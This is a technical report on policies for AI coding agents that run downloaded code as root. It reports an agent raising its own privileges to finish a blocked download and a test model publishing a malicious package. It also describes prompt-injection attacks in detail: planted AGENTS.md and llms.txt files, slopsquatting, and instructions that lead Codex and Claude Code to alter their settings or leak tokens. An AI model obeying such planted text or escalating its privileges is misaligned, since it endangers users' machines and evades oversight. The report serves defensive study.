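# When an AI agent may run downloaded code with elevated privileges

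## The problem and its terms

AI agents with command-line access can install software, change settings and start programs without a person typing the commands. They download much of the software they install from the internet, and some of it installs only with administrator rights, which on Linux and macOS belong to the root account. A program running as root can read, change or delete almost anything on the machine. Anyone who lets an agent work this way needs a rule for when it may download code and run it with those rights.

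Suppose a developer asks an agent to install a small database tool. The agent opens the vendor's installation page, which gives one line to paste into a terminal:

`curl -fsSL vendor.example/install.sh | sudo bash`

The address is a placeholder, with its https prefix left off. `curl` downloads the file, the vertical bar passes the contents straight to the next program, and `sudo bash` starts that program, a shell, as root. A shell carries out commands it receives as text, so it will run any commands in the file with root's rights. Many reputable projects distribute their software this way.

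### From the proposed command to the root process

In this report, an agent is a language model that acts through tools, especially a shell. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model works through it by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions and can block actions. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) therefore treats a coding agent as a model paired with a harness.

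To follow the vendor's page, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (the shell) and supplies its input (the line above). Before anything runs, the harness checks the request against a tool-use policy, the set of rules that determine which tool calls may run. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a harness of this kind, points out that the component handling tool calls must be able to reject a call before it runs, not just observe it.

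Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a working policy of this sort. Users and their organisations write rules that allow a command, deny it or make the harness request approval first. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in automatic mode a matching rule normally applies immediately, read-only actions and most edits inside the working directory are allowed, and a second model reviews nearly everything else. The reviewer's default block list includes downloading and executing code, such as with `curl | bash`. In manual mode, the same command prompts the developer for approval.

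A rule in a harness differs from advice in a prompt because it applies whatever the model has concluded. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a defence text with instructions for an agent to check whether a command downloads and executes remote code, look out for `sudo`, and get the user's explicit approval before running anything downloaded. This is sensible advice and may well improve the model's choices, but the model still decides whether to follow it.

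If the harness allows the call, it starts a shell under the developer's own account, and that shell starts `curl` and `sudo` at the same time. `curl` contacts the vendor's server, though a network policy can still block the connection or require approval. OpenAI, another AI company, runs its coding agent Codex internally under such a policy. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the policy as allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar domains. Meanwhile, `sudo` checks whether the developer's account may act as root and, depending on how the machine's owner configured it, may also require a password. If the account is permitted and no password is required, the tool call gains root access without further checks.

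The new root shell then reads the script from the pipe and executes commands as they arrive, without needing to save a copy to disk. Neither the model nor the developer has read the script, though the model has read the installation page. The script may run hundreds of commands, fetch further files and leave a service running in the background. These steps are not tool calls, so the harness can't check them individually. It could approve or refuse only the original one-line command, and it gets back only the text the script prints.

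Downloaded code is any script, package, binary or skill (a bundle of instructions and sometimes programs that extends an agent) that comes from outside the machine and that the machine's owner does not yet trust. In the example, it includes the script and everything the script fetches. Packages count because an install command can execute arbitrary code from the package, as *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* notes, even though installing one looks like copying files. Privileged execution means running code with more authority than the agent's ordinary account has. In the example, `sudo` provides that authority.

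### Why root makes untrusted code worse

Removing `sudo` from the command does not make an unknown script safe, because a hostile script can still do harm running as the developer. *Authority Is Not a String* ranks shell execution as the broadest effect a coding agent's tools can have, since an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's version history or install packages, all with the user's privileges. On a laptop with one user, the files most worth stealing are probably the ones that user can read without root.

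Running known code with elevated privileges is a more familiar risk. An agent that restarts a system service as root may restart the wrong one, but it does so using a program the owner already has and relies on.

A hostile downloaded script that runs with elevated privileges can do three things it could not do as an ordinary user. It can alter the system, for instance by replacing standard programs or adding a service that starts at every boot. It can access every other account on the machine. It can also change the controls used to monitor the agent, a risk specific to AI agents.

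Those controls are often files. On Linux, an administrator can put an organisation's rules for Claude Code in a directory under `/etc`, as Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains, and OpenAI lists `/etc/codex/requirements.toml` as a location for rules that administrators enforce on Codex. Linux normally lets only root write there, which protects the files from an agent working under the developer's account but not from a script that runs as root. On Windows, writing to the corresponding file or registry key takes administrator rights, according to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*. An organisation can also deliver Claude Code's rules from a server, but the program that applies them is still on the developer's machine, where a root process could replace it.

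Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, a coding agent from the company Sourcegraph, that did not require root. Hostile text led the agent to edit its own settings file and add commands to the list that ran automatically. The agent's ordinary account could write to that file. Moving such a file into a directory that only root can write to prevents this, but a single install script run as root can undo the protection.

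Running a bad script as root also makes recovery harder. If the script runs as the developer, an administrator can log in as root and inspect the damage with tools the script could not touch. But a script running as root could have altered those tools and the local logs, so it is usually prudent to rebuild the machine.

### What an agent changes

Human administrators also paste lines like this one into terminals, often without reading the script. An agent can be more careful than a person in a hurry, because it can save the script to a file and read every line before proposing to run it. But an agent differs from an administrator in ways that affect what a policy can leave to the agent's judgment.

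The main difference is how the agent chooses its next step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which the model produces a thought, takes an action, observes the result, and bases its next thought on that observation. The text of the installation page therefore becomes part of the same input as the developer's request, and the model works out its next command from both.

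That makes possible prompt injection, which Anthropic defines as an attacker's attempt to override or manipulate an AI assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. In the example, someone who can edit the vendor's page might add a sentence claiming that the checksum is out of date and that the installer should skip it. If the model obeys, the attacker has removed a safeguard without needing access to the agent or the machine. Besides web pages, *Authority Is Not a String* lists instruction files that a harness loads automatically from a project, skill files, comments in source code and the printed output of earlier commands. The output of one installer could therefore contain instructions about the next.

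A simple ban on following instructions found in web pages would make agents nearly useless for this task, because the developer wants the agent to learn from the page how to install the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the problem with dynamic code loading, in which a program takes in new code while it runs. This is useful and common but hard to secure. They distinguish a helpful adjustment from an injection by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. The vendor's own install command falls within what the developer asked for, but a line on the same page about switching off the firewall probably does not. The hard case is an attacker's install command on a convincing copy of the vendor's page, which may look exactly like the real one. In one attack they collected, a web page walked an agent through copying a command and pasting it into a terminal, a trick that swindlers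 first used on people.

Speed makes this worse because an agent can go from reading a web page to running code as root within seconds. A team may also have many agents doing this at once, with nobody watching the installations.

Asking the same model whether the command is safe does not help much either. The attacker's text is still in view when it answers, and its judgment is probabilistic in any case. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly denies access 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who can keep trying will look for the one per cent of cases in which it fails. A model's assurance that a script looks fine is some evidence, but a policy based only on that assurance leaves the decision to the component that the attacker is best placed to influence.

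### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do and what the defender may assume. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, sets out one that fits the example well. In this model, the agent is benign but fallible. It tries to do what its user wants but may misread things, make mistakes or be fooled by hostile text. The attacker cannot directly modify the agent's code or the infrastructure, and acts only through material the agent takes in. The underlying systems work as designed.

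Goel represents the agent as a tuple, *A* = (*M*, *T*, *E*, *P*), where *M* is the model, *T* its tools, *E* the environment in which they run and *P* the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when *P* exceeds the minimum the task requires and spreads through the tools, especially when untrusted text influences their use. In the install example, *T* is the shell, *E* is the developer's machine, and *P* is everything the developer's account may do, including `sudo`. The agent can use `sudo` for the whole session, although the task requires it in one step at most. Goel calls such rights, which tools inherit from their surroundings, ambient authority.

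Running downloaded code with elevated privileges changes the threat model in two ways. First, the attacker may control the script as well as the page, for instance by breaking into the vendor's server. The agent can then read a legitimate page, follow its user's instructions exactly and still run hostile code. Second, the assumption that the attacker cannot modify the agent's code or the infrastructure holds only until the script starts as root. A check is therefore reliable only if it happens before the script runs or somewhere the root process cannot reach.

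Goel's model does not cover an agent that works against its user of its own accord. Rules enforced by a harness would also constrain such an agent, but a rule adequate against a fallible agent may be too weak against one that looks for gaps.

### Four candidate conditions

A run is admissible when it meets every condition that the policy sets. Four conditions are serious candidates:

- Need: the task cannot succeed without the extra privilege.
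- Verification: a check has shown that the code is the expected code from the expected source.
- Confinement: the code runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can read, change or contact.
- Approval: a person with the authority to do so, or a model acting as reviewer, has permitted this particular run.

To assess need, the agent would check whether the tool in the vendor's line could be installed in the developer's home directory without `sudo`. To verify the script, the agent would have to save it before running it, compute its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) and compare that with a value from a source it has reason to trust. A match shows that the file is the expected one, but the file could still be harmful.

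The other two conditions, sandboxing and approval, are often confused. In OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox sets technical boundaries, while the approval policy decides when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. The boundaries also apply to the commands that Codex starts, including package managers. For the install script, a sandbox might be a throwaway virtual machine that holds none of the developer's keys. The database tool would then be installed in the virtual machine, though the developer may have wanted it on the laptop. Approval might be a prompt showing the command, and Anthropic makes users responsible for reviewing commands before they approve them. But a developer who reviews the vendor's line sees an address and the word `sudo`, not the contents of the script.

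The four conditions did not originate with AI. All of them appear in the 2020 revision of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute NIST, where they are spread over several optional controls. One control has organisations permit only software on an authorised list and recommends that they consider checking that software by signature, checksum or hash. Another requires user-installed software to run in a confined environment with limited privileges if its origin is a concern. A third covers executable code from sources with little or no warranty, and requires both confinement and explicit approval from designated people. The strictest prohibits such code unless there is a compelling operational requirement and official approval. An organisation may adopt several of these controls together, but no single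 control requires all four conditions. An installer that requires root is also hard to reconcile with the phrase "limited privileges".

Which of the four a policy must require, and whether any one is enough by itself, depends on what each can do against a script that runs as root. The following sections describe how such code reaches an agent's shell, then examine each of the four in turn.

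## How downloaded code reaches an agent's shell, and how often agents run it

Besides the one-line command, the vendor may offer its database tool as an installer to save and run, a package in a public registry, a source repository or a skill, and its documentation may specify which one an agent should use. These routes differ in whose authority the downloaded code runs under and in when it first runs. A check must happen before the code first runs to be useful.

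| Route | When foreign code first executes | Under whose authority |
|---|---|---|
| Script piped into a shell | When the shell reads the first complete command, possibly before the download ends | The shell's account: root with `sudo bash` |
| File saved, then run | When a separate command starts the file | The account that runs that command |
| Package | During installation if the package has an install or build script, otherwise at first use | The account that runs the package manager, or later the program |
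| Cloned repository | Usually at the first build or test run | The agent's account |
| Agent skill | When the agent starts a bundled program or follows a command in the skill | The agent's account, unless the command uses `sudo` |
| Instruction file that names a package | When the agent installs or starts that package | The agent's account, unless the command uses `sudo` |

### From download to first execution

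Piping a script into a shell gives the least opportunity to check it, because the shell can run the first lines while `curl` is still downloading the rest. Even if the script is first viewed in a browser, the shell may receive a different one, because a server can send different text in response to each request.

When an agent saves a downloaded file, nothing in it executes until a second command starts it, and the harness can hold that command until someone has checked the file. If the agent downloads and runs the file in a single tool call, the harness can't pause between the two steps.

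Packages can run code during installation. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, a package can include install scripts, which the npm program has traditionally run automatically. Another package manager, pnpm, has blocked them by default since version 10 unless the project allows them. Python's installer, pip, runs a package's build code if the package arrives as source. If it arrives in the prebuilt format, pip only unpacks it, and the code normally doesn't run until a program imports it. On Debian and Ubuntu, the package manager runs as root to install system software, and so do the scripts inside each package. Using `sudo apt install` on a file from the vendor's website therefore gives the vendor as much authority as running the vendor's script with `sudo bash`.

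One install command also tends to bring in packages that the agent didn't name, and even a genuine package can have malicious releases. In March 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, were live on PyPI, the main Python registry, for 46 minutes. An agent that chose the right library from the right registry could still have received malicious code. Willison (2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in that time. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which allowed the malicious versions. The download count doesn't measure how many machines were infected, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

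Cloning a repository with Git copies files and normally runs none of them. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* describes an attack that the firm Manifold Security devised against coding agents through a repository's files. The attack did not work through cloning, so the hostile repository had to arrive as a complete folder, for instance in a zip file or on a shared drive. Claude Code, Cursor and Goose had patches by the time Manifold published, but exploits still worked against Codex and three other agents.

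The first foreign code in a clone usually runs when the agent builds the project or runs its tests. Some agents have run it sooner because they load settings from the project folder. Check Point Research found that one settings file could make Claude Code execute a command as soon as it opened a project. Another could silently start an MCP server, a program that supplies an agent with extra tools. Both flaws have since been fixed, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish report on the research. But in July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute demonstrated another exploit that allowed remote code execution in Claude Code and Codex, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports.

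Skills and instruction files work differently, because much of their content is plain text. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md for Codex or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, contains directions for how an agent should work in a particular folder. Loading the text doesn't run any code. Downloaded code runs only once the agent acts on the text, and the harness then receives an install command that looks like any other.

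One route can also lead to another. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious library built by the company's security testers. The library wrote its own AGENTS.md file when Codex's environment built the project. The file led Codex to add an unwanted delay to the program it was editing and to leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. That is fair for the first execution, since the library's code was already running. But the attack also means that a policy cannot treat an instruction file as the developer's own words just because it is in the developer's project.

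### Invented and unclaimed package names

An install command identifies a package by name, and most registries give an unused name to whoever registers it first. Attackers have long registered slight misspellings of popular package names. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Security Problems for AI Agents*, argues that agents make this worse because they look up packages without a person there to notice a wrong name.

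Language models are another source of bad names because they sometimes invent packages. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the packages the code required against the registries. Of about 2.23 million package references, 19.7 per cent were to packages that did not exist, with more than 205,000 different names among them. Commercial models averaged about 5 per cent and open models about 22 per cent.

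An invented name is useful to an attacker only if models produce it again. To test this, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to invented names and ran each ten more times. They found that 43 per cent of the invented names came back in all ten runs. An attacker could therefore query a model, collect the names it tends to invent and register them in advance. This attack is commonly called slopsquatting, and the security company Trend Micro titled its study of it *Slopsquatting*.

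The 2024 rates come from older models that could not look anything up. Trend Micro tested coding agents, and the web version of its report, TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, explains that advanced agents use extra reasoning and tools to catch some invented names before they reach the code. The old percentages probably overstate how often a current agent invents a package. However, checking that a name exists no longer helps once an attacker has registered it, because the check then succeeds.

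Invented names also persist after the session that produced them. A researcher at the security company Aikido found a command for a non-existent npm package in agent skills that people had copied from one another. Aikido's *Agent Skills Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes the spread as "viral, but shallow", with no major repositories affected. The researcher registered the name as a harmless placeholder before anyone could abuse it. Skills look like documentation, so people who copy them check them less carefully than they would check code.

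### The Pandex study of vendor documentation

Vendors' official documentation also contains unclaimed names. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models, often with a longer version called llms-full.txt. On a software vendor's site, these files may include install commands. In August 2026, news outlets reported on a study of such files by Pandex, an Israeli start-up.

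Its researchers scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to the press report quoted in Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026). They found 8,265 files, of which 120, each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) gives a total of 227 such references, while Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 8,565 files and 237 references. Each pair of figures differs by one digit, which suggests a copying error. With either file count, about one file in seventy pointed to an unregistered package or domain.

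Most of the causes are mundane, such as typing errors and packages that no longer exist, do not exist yet or have moved, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of the domains had expired registrations, and others were abandoned addresses on hosting services. The install line in the example also depends on a domain. If the vendor let that domain lapse but left the line in its documentation, the domain's next owner could choose what the developer's machine runs as root.

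To find out whether agents act on these references, the Pandex researchers registered a handful of the free names and published harmless packages under them. Any machine that ran one would contact the researchers' server. The first contact came after four minutes, as Tom's Hardware reports, and one from a Fortune 500 company arrived within the hour. A few dozen more followed, from other large companies and from start-ups. The packages also recorded the chain of processes that had started each install, which showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

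The process records matter because a contact alone would be weak evidence that an agent was involved. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. A model under test had published a malicious package on PyPI, and the package ran on 15 systems, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs packages to test them. Some of Pandex's contacts could likewise have come from scanners. Neither Schneier nor Tom's Hardware gives a breakdown by agent or reports that any of the test packages ran as root.

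In one case, the file published by Clerk, a company that provides login services for websites, contained a command to download and run an npm package that did not exist. An unknown attacker had already registered the name and put malware under it. Clerk corrected the file after the researchers warned it. According to Xakep, the company added that agents which already had the matching program from Clerk's own package were safe, but others could have installed the malware. Security monitoring on the machine might have missed the download, since it would have recorded only a familiar agent using a familiar package manager and registry.

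Pandex also measured how often particular models ran the test package. The researchers asked each agent to build and run a project with a vendor's software, using that vendor's documentation. The request contained no link, no mention of llms.txt and no hidden instruction. Two OpenAI models, which Tom's Hardware calls GPT-5 Luna and Sol, ran the package at least 90 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30 per cent of the time.

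Tom's Hardware attributes the higher rates to the greater autonomy of frontier models. Three models are too few to show that, and the article does not give the number of attempts. Anthropic has since released newer models. Even at the lower rate of three in ten attempts, a company with many agents would soon have one run unclaimed code.

llms.txt may not matter much across the web as a whole. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages, cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sistrix that under 0.005 per cent of websites have the file. It also cites two months of server logs from one site, in which another firm, Semrush, saw no visits from the main AI crawlers. But those crawlers collect pages in bulk, whereas a coding agent looks up documentation because it is about to install something. Pandex's callbacks are better evidence about that kind of lookup.

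Tom's Hardware also argues that having agents verify everything in llms.txt would defeat the file's purpose, which is to save them work. A policy can require less, because agents only need to check the lines they are about to execute. The package checks described in a later section can start with those lines.

### Forever Security's planted instruction files

The vendors in the Pandex study did not intend to mislead agents, but the file that Forever Security reported in October 2026 was written to do so. The company sells software that monitors AI agents, which had stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the instruction to install the package came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file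 had got there.

A website can put a file in the downloads folder without a click from the user, because common browsers save downloads there without asking where each file should go. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site Bleeping Computer confirmed this with a harmless file. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a program from the internet, but not before an agent reads a text file.

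Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then tested the planted file on Codex. They opened Codex in the folder and gave it an unrelated task. In more than 90 per cent of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and ran the attacker's code. Most runs used a harmless stand-in, and the researchers ran the real package once, inside an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

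The researchers found Claude much harder to fool, and for Claude Code they had to write a different file with a different aim. The new file contained instructions to change Claude Code's settings so that its traffic, along with the user's login token, would go to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code made the change about 50 per cent of the time.

The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that Codex is nearly twice as vulnerable. Codex executed foreign code in 90 per cent of runs. The 50 per cent figure is for a settings change that could expose an account without executing any foreign code. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) describes the 50 per cent as the rate at which Claude Code handled remote code, but Help Net Security's more detailed account reports code execution within the same session in about a fifth of tests. That rate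 is not fairly comparable with the Codex figure either, because an actual attacker wrote the Codex file and the researchers wrote the Claude one.

Forever, a firm that monitors agents, also has a commercial interest in alarming results. By its own data, about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, but those customers may not be typical users. Its main advice, however, is free to follow. It recommends that users not start an agent in that folder and that they read any instruction file they did not write.

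Attackers can also plant text in issues, the problem reports that users file against a software project. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a benchmark of such attacks from Concordia University, for which Singh, Yang and Chen made 696 hostile variants of six issues from two open-source Python projects. Vaughan's headline figure is a 79 per cent success rate for attacks that targeted AGENTS.md.

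Neither of Forever's attacks needed root. The settings file that Codex changed is in the user's home directory, where the agent's ordinary account can write. The attacker's command then starts with every later Codex session on that machine, in any project, including sessions where the developer lets the agent use `sudo`.

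## Which executions are privileged, and how the need for privilege can be removed

Downloaded code runs with the privileges of the process that executes it. `sudo` in a command is one sign that those privileges are elevated, but a process can have elevated privileges without any sign in the command. Anyone applying a policy therefore has to establish what privileges a run would have before judging whether the task needs them.

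### Accounts, root and capabilities

Every Linux process runs under a user account, which the kernel (the core of the operating system) identifies by a number. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the process's user and group numbers with the file's permissions. The root account is number 0, and a process running as root traditionally bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*.

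An ordinary process can't give itself user ID 0, which belongs to root. One way to get it is to start a set-user-ID program, whose file has a permission bit set that makes the kernel run the program as the file's owner. `sudo` is such a program, and root owns it, so it is already running as root when it checks whether the caller may run the requested command.

Linux also divides root's authority into units called capabilities, which a process can hold separately. A web server that listens on port 443 needs only the capability for port numbers below 1024. An administrator can attach a capability to a program file, and a process that runs the file then gains it. Granting only the needed capability limits the damage if someone compromises the program, but capabilities vary greatly in power. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so many operations that, according to the Linux manual, it could plausibly be called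 "the new root". Another capability lets a process write to any file regardless of permissions, which is probably enough for a hostile script to take over the machine.

On macOS, root and `sudo` work much the same way, although Apple's System Integrity Protection stops even root from changing certain system files. On Windows, an administrator's programs normally start with ordinary rights, and the administrator approves a User Account Control prompt to start one with full rights. Many Windows services run under the SYSTEM account, which has at least as much authority as an administrator.

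### Privilege that a search for "sudo" misses

Suppose the developer's harness blocks any command containing `sudo`, and the vendor's page offers this line instead:

`curl -fsSL vendor.example/install.sh | bash`

Many install scripts call `sudo` themselves, without the harness detecting it. A password prompt might still stop the script, but `sudo` doesn't always show one. According to Debian's `sudo` manual, a caller needs no password if it is already root or if the machine's rules have switched off authentication for that user or command. After a successful login, `sudo` also accepts further commands in the same terminal without a password, by default for five minutes, according to the Linux manual's *sudoers_timestamp(5)*. An agent working in the terminal where the developer has just typed a password for `sudo` may therefore get root access without a prompt.

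Belonging to certain groups can give a user the equivalent of root access without `sudo`. Docker's software runs programs in isolated environments called containers, using a background service that normally runs as root. Members of the `docker` group can control that service. Docker warns that membership grants root-level privileges and that every process in the member's login session can access the service. That includes an agent and any script it starts. Such a script could use the service to start a container with the machine's whole disk attached, then change system files from inside it.

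A cloud role can have the same effect on a remote machine. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a feature that runs commands on a customer's servers, and AWS's *Setting up Run Command* explains how the `ssm:SendCommand` permission controls who may use it. On Linux, the program that receives these commands normally runs as root. An agent with this permission can therefore run a script as root on a server without calling `sudo`.

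In the simplest case, the harness itself already runs as root, as is common in automated build systems. Every tool call then starts as root, whatever the command. (Root inside a container is more limited, as the section on sandboxing explains.)

| Source of the authority | What the harness may see | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| `sudo` without a password | `bash install.sh` | `sudo -n -l` lists the permitted commands without prompting |
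| Membership of the `docker` group | `bash install.sh` or `docker run` | `id` lists the account's groups |
| Capability attached to a program file | The program's name | `getcap` shows the file's capabilities |
| Cloud administrator role | `aws ssm send-command` | The cloud provider lists the role's permissions |
| Harness running as root | Any command | `id -u` prints 0 |

The harness should run these checks itself, because a misled agent could misreport the results. It can also remove some authority with the Linux setting `no_new_privs`, which stops a process and everything it starts from gaining authority through set-user-ID marks or file capabilities. With it on, `sudo` fails even inside a script. The setting doesn't block privileged actions requested through Docker, because a service that is already root performs them.

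### Flaws in the agent's own program

The harness's authority also matters because the harness has bugs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied agents that people install on their own computers and that run with all the privileges of the user who starts them. Every component has those privileges, from the one that builds prompts to the one that checks permissions, so no internal barrier contains a fault. They took this as a premise and did not measure it. They named several such agents but audited the source code of only one, OpenClaw.

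They collected all 602 security advisories for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 May 2026, nearly six a day, and recovered usable vulnerable code for 446 of them. Of these, 146 were of high or critical severity. The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, in which a program fails to enforce its own rules about who may do what. Another 30 involved command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a command.

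The researchers then tested whether automatic scanners could find such flaws. They used the 229 advisories from before April to write 47 rules for the scanner Semgrep and 30 queries for another, CodeQL, then tried them on the 217 later advisories. Semgrep detected 21.7 per cent of the later flaws with its standard rules and 66.8 per cent with the new rules. CodeQL's detection rate rose from 13.8 to 75.1 per cent.

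Those rates are probably too high, because any flag in a file that the fix had changed counted as a detection. On OpenClaw's live code, the new rules produced more than 7,000 findings. A single reviewer checked 50 of them and judged six to be correct.

The number of advisories matters more for a policy on privileged runs than scanner performance does. If an agent's harness runs as root, a flaw in its skill loader can give an attacker root even though the policy never allowed a privileged command. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loader that runs a skill's setup code before the permission check. The harness should therefore run under an ordinary account and leave any root step to a separate, much smaller program.

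### When a task needs privilege

The need condition concerns the developer's goal, and the vendor's command is only one way to achieve it. The vendor's script may need root because it writes to `/usr/local/bin`, a directory for programs that all accounts share. But a developer who only wants to query a database can install the tool anywhere their own account can run it. A driver that loads into the kernel does need privilege, and so does a program that must be available to every account on the machine.

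Whether the code needs root is a sensible condition to test first, because if it doesn't, the policy can deny root without any assessment of the code. The code would still run with the developer's authority, so the other conditions still apply.

An error message is weak evidence that code needs elevated privileges. "Permission denied" shows only that one method failed under the ordinary account, and a hostile script can print the same words or exit unless it is run as root. An agent may also try to work around a refusal so that it can finish its task. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes a test from March 2026 in which an agent raised its own privileges to complete a blocked download.

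A policy can make the need for root easier to check by requiring the agent to name the exact operation that needs it, such as writing one file to one directory. The harness can then confirm that the ordinary account lacks permission for that operation. The developer has to decide whether the file must go in that directory, unless a list that the machine's owner wrote in advance already covers it.

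### Installing the tool without root

Many installers accept a target directory. If the vendor's does, the agent can save the script and install the tool in the developer's home directory:

```
curl -fsSLo install.sh vendor.example/install.sh
bash install.sh --prefix "$HOME/.local"
```

Here `--prefix` stands for the vendor's name for the option. The harness can run the two lines as separate tool calls, which leaves time to check the file between them, and can set `no_new_privs` for the second. A hostile script could then do only the harm that the developer's own account could do, provided that account has no other way to gain root.

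One disadvantage of installing a program in the developer's home directory is that any process running as the developer can later replace it. If the developer runs the program with `sudo`, the replacement runs as root. Docker warns of a similar risk with its own group, where malicious code running as a user can alter commands that the user later runs from a shell with more authority. A tool installed in the home directory should therefore always run without elevated privileges.

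With a prebuilt image, the agent's session does not need root. An image is a saved copy of a system from which a virtual machine or container can start. The machine's owner installs the database tool while building the image, and the agent works in a copy of it, using an account that cannot gain root. The installer still runs as root, but on a build machine without the developer's files and before the agent has read any web page. However, the owner has to foresee which tools the agent will need. The agent also must not control the ordinary Docker service, since that would give it root access again. The harness can start the container instead, or the owner can use Docker's rootless mode, in which the service runs without root.

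### Reducing the root step to a copy

Sometimes the tool does have to go in a shared directory. The agent can then download and build it under the ordinary account and use root only to copy the result:

```
sudo install -o root -g root -m 0755 build/dbtool /usr/local/bin/dbtool
```

The `install` command is a standard program that copies a file and sets its owner and permissions. Only this program, which the machine's owner already trusts, runs as root, and none of the downloaded code does. The more familiar `sudo make install` is much riskier because it runs instructions from the downloaded project as root.

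Even copying the built file can be unsafe. The file is in a directory that the agent's account can write to, so a process left over from the build could swap it after someone has checked it, or replace it with a symbolic link, which is a pointer to another file. If the link pointed to the system's password hashes, `install` would copy them to a place where every account could read them. The OpenClaw advisories that Zhang and colleagues collected include 15 about following symbolic links and ten about something changing after it was checked but before it was used.

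A small helper program owned by root can prevent both attacks. It refuses to follow links, copies the file into a directory that only root can write to, checks the hash of that copy, and moves it to a fixed destination. The `sudo` rules can then allow the developer's account to run only that helper as root. Downloaded code will still run as root if root ever runs the installed tool, for example through a service that starts it at boot.

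### Authorising operations one by one

AWS has built a more general way to limit what a script can do with a machine's authority. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes the system, called Rex, which the company released as open source on 4 May 2026 (Freestone, 2026, *AWS Rex Is a Big Step for Agentic AI Security*). Rex runs scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the machine. A script can affect the machine only by calling operations that Rex supplies, such as reading or writing a file. Rex checks each operation against a policy written in the Cedar language before performing it.

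In AWS's example, the policy lets a script open and read files. The script tries to write to `/tmp/hello.txt` and then read the file back. Rex blocks the write and returns an error with the forbidden action and the file path. Once the owner adds the two missing actions to the policy, the same script works.

The machine's owner controls the policy. Trusted Remote Execution's *Remote Execution via SSM* describes a setup where the caller sends only a script. The caller's AWS role determines which prepared endpoints the caller may use, and each endpoint has a fixed policy. In Trusted Remote Execution's *Ideas*, the same restrictions apply to scripts from agents and from people, so an agent can't loosen them by claiming that its script is safe.

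The sample setup appears to have a weakness of its own, because it inserts the caller's script into a shell command between single quotes. Unless something else filters the text, a script containing a single quote could end the quotation early, and the shell would run whatever followed, outside Rex's control. Anyone adapting the sample should pass the script another way, such as in a file.

Rex could handle the copy step under a policy that permits writing only `/usr/local/bin/dbtool`. It could not run the vendor's installer, which is a shell script, so the agent would have to work out the necessary steps and write them in Rhai. That is reasonable for a single program but not for an installer with hundreds of commands. The policy also doesn't check the file's contents, so Rex would still write a malicious program to the permitted path.

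### Permissions that end with the task

Even a narrow permission can outlast its purpose. For example, after a user enters a password, `sudo` allows further commands without it for five minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a remedy for coding agents called PORTICO, a reference monitor that sits outside the agent, checks every relevant action, and cannot be altered by the agent.

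PORTICO works from a task contract that someone writes before the agent starts. The contract lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end those later permissions, and what PORTICO must always refuse. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program and starts with access to one source file and its test. When it requests a second file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a token that works only for that file and that kind of access. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle.

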